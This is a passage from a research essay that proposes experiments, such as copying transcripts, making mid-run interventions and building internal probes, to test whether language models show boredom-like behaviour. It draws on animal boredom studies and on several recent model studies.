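The mink from plain cages touched the stimuli sooner, regardless of category (p = 0.003). They also spent more time in contact with them overall (p = 0.0005), although within single categories the difference was significant only for ambiguous stimuli. They showed no more signs of fear than the other mink. They also ate more treats, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. This pattern fits boredom much better than apathy.

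A second analysis ignored the three categories and gave p-values below 0.0001 for every measure of interest. But it seems to count each test as an independent observation, although the cages differed between animals and there were only 29 animals. The first analysis is a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

Another possible explanation for the result is that a maraca was less novel to the mink in enriched cages, which received a new object every month. *Bored at home?*, a review of research on laboratory rats and mice, found 33 publications on novelty-seeking but no clear effect of enriched housing on it, partly because the usual tests also measure general activity.

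### Copying a run at the moment of the test

A researcher can copy a transcript, introduce a new subject in one copy, and let the other continue undisturbed. The two copies are identical up to that point, which isn't possible with mink because the same animal can't be in both cages at once. The five tests below are proposals for free-running transcripts, although several studies have done something close to one of them.

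Each test should start from both stale moments, when the last few turns have added little to the rest of the run, and fresh moments at around the same turn number in other runs, when the last few turns are still adding a lot. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, its behaviour probably doesn't depend on how much new material the subject still offers.

The undisturbed copy is essential because a run chosen at its lowest point will often recover by chance. Novelty also has more room to rise from a low value than from a high one, so a larger rise at stale moments would be weak evidence. It is better to record whether the model takes up the new subject and how long it stays on it, and to leave the experimenter's words out of every score.

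If a model changes subject at 30% of fresh moments and 50% of stale ones, researchers would need about 93 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A new subject, then the old one again

In the first test, one copy receives a passing mention of something new, such as how bees choose a nest. The other receives a mention of equal length about the current subject. The model should be free to ignore the mention, so it shouldn't be a direct question, because assistants answer almost any question.

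Kong and colleagues similarly added unrelated passages to the prompts every 30 rounds in three 200-round runs. The passages displaced the runs only temporarily. Distance from start averaged 0.203 and cross-run distance averaged 0.302, which Kong and colleagues describe as continued low diversity.

The first figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to undisturbed runs of the same model and length. Undisturbed runs averaged 0.192 late in the 1,000-round experiment, but that average combines five models. An average over the whole run also doesn't show how quickly each disturbance faded. That would require measuring the distance one, two and five rounds after each passage.

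We'd expect this brief effect from looping or from a walk that is pulled back to its centre. It is weak evidence against a search for new material, because the passages never entered the stored history and the model had little chance to develop them. The subjects Ono Filho inserted did stay in the context, but their effect still faded.

The second test brings back the old subject after, say, ten turns on something else. One copy of the run receives a bare mention of lighthouses, and another a fact about them that the run hasn't covered. If the model left because the subject was used up, it should leave quickly again after the bare mention and stay longer after the new fact. The earlier turns must still be in the context, since otherwise what they covered can't affect the model's response.

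### Continue, switch or stop

The third test lets the model choose whether to continue with the current subject, move to another or end the run. The software should carry out whatever the model chooses. It should also list the options in random order, because models can favour an option just for its position.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) used a related test. The software paused a conversation for a "well-being check" and let the model answer with one of two emoji, one to continue and one to switch to a new interaction with a cleared context. It then deleted the question and the answer and resumed the conversation.

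Three features make that wording unsuitable for studying boredom. It mentions feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable, so a switch could express distress. It treats leaving the conversation and starting something else as one option, so withdrawal can't be separated from the desire to do something different. It also includes a statement that the model's answer won't affect the conversation.

Being able to end the conversation may change what a model writes. Heslop (2024), in *Development of a theoretical approach for investigating the occurrence of boredom*, expects a bored animal either to switch goals or to find a way to persevere with its current one. If the animal judges that it has too little control to relieve its boredom, Heslop expects behaviour that serves no goal. A model that must produce another turn has very little control, so an exchange of emoji could be its version of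 this behaviour. Giving the model a way to end the conversation in half of the runs would test this idea. If the idea is right, those runs should end at the point where the others start to lose content.

Heslop also points out that most animal studies report only totals, such as the time spent on each behaviour, which don't show how behaviour changes. Totals have the same limitation here, because a model that chooses "switch" in 20% of tests might do so at random or only when it has exhausted its subject.

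### Do reported motivation and choice agree?

A choice is more informative if it agrees with other signs of interest. *Motivation in Large Language Models* tested for such agreement in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model rated its motivation from 0 to 100 before each task. In separate sessions, it chose between two tasks and did the one it chose.

The motivation ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same task. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, at 0.33 to 0.41. They correlated with answer length at only 0.18 to 0.30, and so accounted for about 3% to 9% of its variation.

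Much of this agreement could come from differences between tasks. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, while repetitive or exhausting tasks such as counting to a billion got low ones. No model can finish counting to a billion, so a low rating and a poor result may both reflect how unreasonable the request is. Comparing ratings of the same task at different points in a run would avoid this problem.

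The study also added discouraging prefixes, including one that told the model the task was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard". Effort, performance and length all fell. That prefix might discourage a person, but a model trained to follow instructions could also treat it as a request for less effort. Prefixes meant to motivate the model raised the ratings but didn't reliably improve the work.

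For free-running transcripts, the main gap is that the results don't show whether interest falls over time as a model exhausts a subject, because the models rated and performed separate tasks. Researchers could copy the transcript every ten turns, ask for an interest rating in the copy, and then discard it. They could then check whether the ratings fall as novelty falls and whether they predict the next change of subject.

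### Rich and dull material of equal length

The fourth test compares material that differs in how interesting it is but not in length. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of it on separate tasks with 20 models. In every trial, a model chose between a short version of a task and one exactly twice as long, then did the version it chose. Three types of task were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

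Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even at the same output length, so a dislike of long answers can't explain the difference. The difference was also larger in more capable models. Its correlation with an index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among nine that didn't reason.

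The models may have been avoiding mistakes instead of tedium. Every item in the tedious tasks has a correct answer, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that makes an error in 1% of conversions has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 completely right but only a 20% chance with 160. Repetitive tasks without right answers, such as writing the same greeting to 80 people, would separate the two explanations.

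The experiment also measured a preference at the start of a task, whereas boredom should build up during one. *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) compared rats on the two kinds of task. A transcript version could give one copy of a run 4,000 tokens of tide tables and a second copy 4,000 tokens of varied lighthouse history, with both split over the same number of turns.

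Afterwards, both copies would receive the same ten optional subjects, like the stimuli in the mink study. Some could come from Wang and colleagues, whose models liked explaining concepts but preferred questions that led to the kind of thing they write when free to write anything. They avoided obscene questions and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The model should take up more of the new subjects in every category if dull material produces something like boredom, and fewer if it produces something like apathy.

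Language models tend to copy earlier text, which makes the first result less likely. After 4,000 tokens of tide tables, copying would produce another tide table, so it would be hard to explain greater interest in other subjects by copying.

### Handing the transcript to another model

Giving a long transcript to a fresh instance of the same model doesn't test for boredom. If the fresh instance receives exactly the same text in the same format, it computes the same probabilities as the original, because a language model doesn't carry tiredness from turn to turn outside its context and any external memory. If a model is bored at turn 40, the cause has to be in the text it receives at that turn.

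The fifth test therefore changes either the model that continues the transcript or the one that wrote it. In the first version, a different model continues the transcript. If it changes subject at the same points, something in the text may cause the change, as may have happened when Kimi K2 took over the conversation between copies of Sonnet 4.5. In the second, the original model continues a transcript that another model wrote. If it still leaves subjects when there is little new left to say about them, the pattern doesn't depend on having its own phrases and habits in the context.

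Agreement between models wouldn't rule out disengagement, because both may respond similarly to exhausted material. Researchers can help separate the two explanations by inserting the same sentence at a fresh moment, when a run is still producing new material. If the sentence itself invites a change, it should have much the same effect there.

### What each pattern predicts

The table gives the expected results for a run that follows only one pattern. Real runs may mix patterns, for instance by switching topics several times and then looping.

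| Proposed test | Drift | Looping | Switching after a subject is used up | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a new subject | Takes it up equally often at stale and fresh moments | Changes briefly, then returns to the old phrases | Takes it up more often at stale moments and develops it | Replies briefly or ignores it |
| Return to the old subject | Stays as long as on any other subject | Resumes the old phrases | Leaves quickly unless there is new information | Stays brief, even with new information |
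| Offer to continue, switch or stop | Choices don't depend on novelty | Continues, or chooses to switch but repeats itself | Chooses to switch more often as novelty falls | Chooses to stop more often as output thins |
| Give rich or dull material | Leaves both at the same rate | Repeats the dull material sooner | Leaves dull material sooner and takes up more new subjects of every kind | Takes up fewer new subjects of every kind |
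| Change the model or the author | Each model leaves at its own steady rate | Another model may copy the loop or break it | The original model leaves worn-out subjects whoever wrote the text | The original model thins out whoever wrote the text |

The first test can't show whether short replies to a new subject come from withdrawal or from the model copying the length of the many short replies in its context. Clearing all but the last few turns in another copy would help separate the two. If full-length replies then return on any subject, including the old one, the context was probably the cause.

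Researchers should also specify in advance which results would count as evidence against the model switching after a subject is used up. A reasonable rule would require the model to choose to switch more often at stale moments and then produce more new material than the undisturbed copy. The model would fail this test if it announced a change but carried on as before.

### Are there probes for boredom?

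Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its transcripts. A probe is a calculation that turns this activity into a score for some concept. *Don't Ask* built a boredom probe for each of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using a scale from bored to interested.

To build it, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under two system prompts, one for a bored assistant and one for an interested assistant. They took the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets of answers as a direction, and could then score any new text by how far the model's activity lay along it. When they pushed the activity one way or the other along this direction while the model wrote, a second language model could usually tell which way they had pushed.

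Across 100 ten-turn conversations per model, the probe's interest score fell on average, but when asked, the models rated their interest higher at the end than at the beginning.

Asking a model to rate its state moved the median probe score by 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last answer moved it just as far. Researchers should therefore take the score before asking anything, and delete the question afterwards.

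A falling score isn't yet evidence of boredom. The probe may partly detect the flat style of its boredom prompt, which is closer to apathy than to boredom, and ordinary conversations also change in other ways over ten turns. The score would be stronger evidence of boredom if it fell faster on dull material, recovered when the subject changed, and predicted when the model would leave.

Researchers could also derive a boredom direction from stories about bored characters, without asking the model to play a bored assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Anthropic describes the method, the model wrote short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and the researchers recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories.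 A boredom direction made this way would probably also respond to stories about bored people, so researchers would have to check that it responds to a worn-out subject when nobody in the text is bored.

### Could a model pass by imitation?

Human writing is full of people who run out of things to say and change the subject. A model trained on it could learn to do the same and pass all five tests. Szeider likewise attributes the behaviour of agents without tasks to training data and architecture rather than genuine self-awareness. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) also provides some evidence that emotion concepts don't depend on assistant training. It applied the story method to a base version of Google's Gemma, and the resulting directions favoured some word fragments related to the relevant emotion, along with many unrelated tokens.

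This objection is very strong against a claim about feelings. If a model would act bored whether or not it felt anything, its acting bored tells us little about what it feels. More behavioural tests wouldn't help much, because human writing also describes how bored people behave in many other situations.

The objection is weaker against a functional claim. On Elpidorou's theory, a mechanism learned from human text can count as boredom if it plays the right role. Anthropic makes a similar point using the example of an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the actor's behavior.

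Imitation remains a serious rival if the model copies only the outward signs. It might have learned that people change the subject after a few pages, or that they find tide tables dull, without registering how much a subject still yields. Four kinds of material could separate these possibilities:

| | Still has something new to give | Has nothing more to give |
|---|---|---|
| Looks interesting | A varied history of lighthouses | Lively prose that keeps restating one fact |
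| Looks dull | A tide table that gradually spells out a message | A tide table that repeats the same day |

A model that responds to how a text looks should leave both tide tables early and stay with both pieces of prose. If it responds instead to how much information a text still offers, it should leave the two texts on the right early. The researchers would first have to confirm that the model can read the hidden message, since it can't respond to information it doesn't detect.

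Interventions inside the model could supply the link between input and output that Elpidorou says a purely behavioural account lacks. Researchers could steer a model's internal activity towards boredom while a subject is still productive, and towards interest once a subject is worn out. If steering towards boredom only made the prose flat, that would confirm only that the probe picks up style. The functional theory predicts that the model would leave the productive subject early and put effort into the next one. Steering towards interest should make it stay with a worn-out subject for longer.

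A functional claim of this kind would be useful even if we never learned whether models feel anything. Suppose an agent has to review 500 similar documents, and its comments get shorter after the first hundred. If monotony is the cause, mixing in different documents should help. If the agent's comments are getting shorter because its context is full of its earlier short ones, clearing the context should help even with the documents in the same order.
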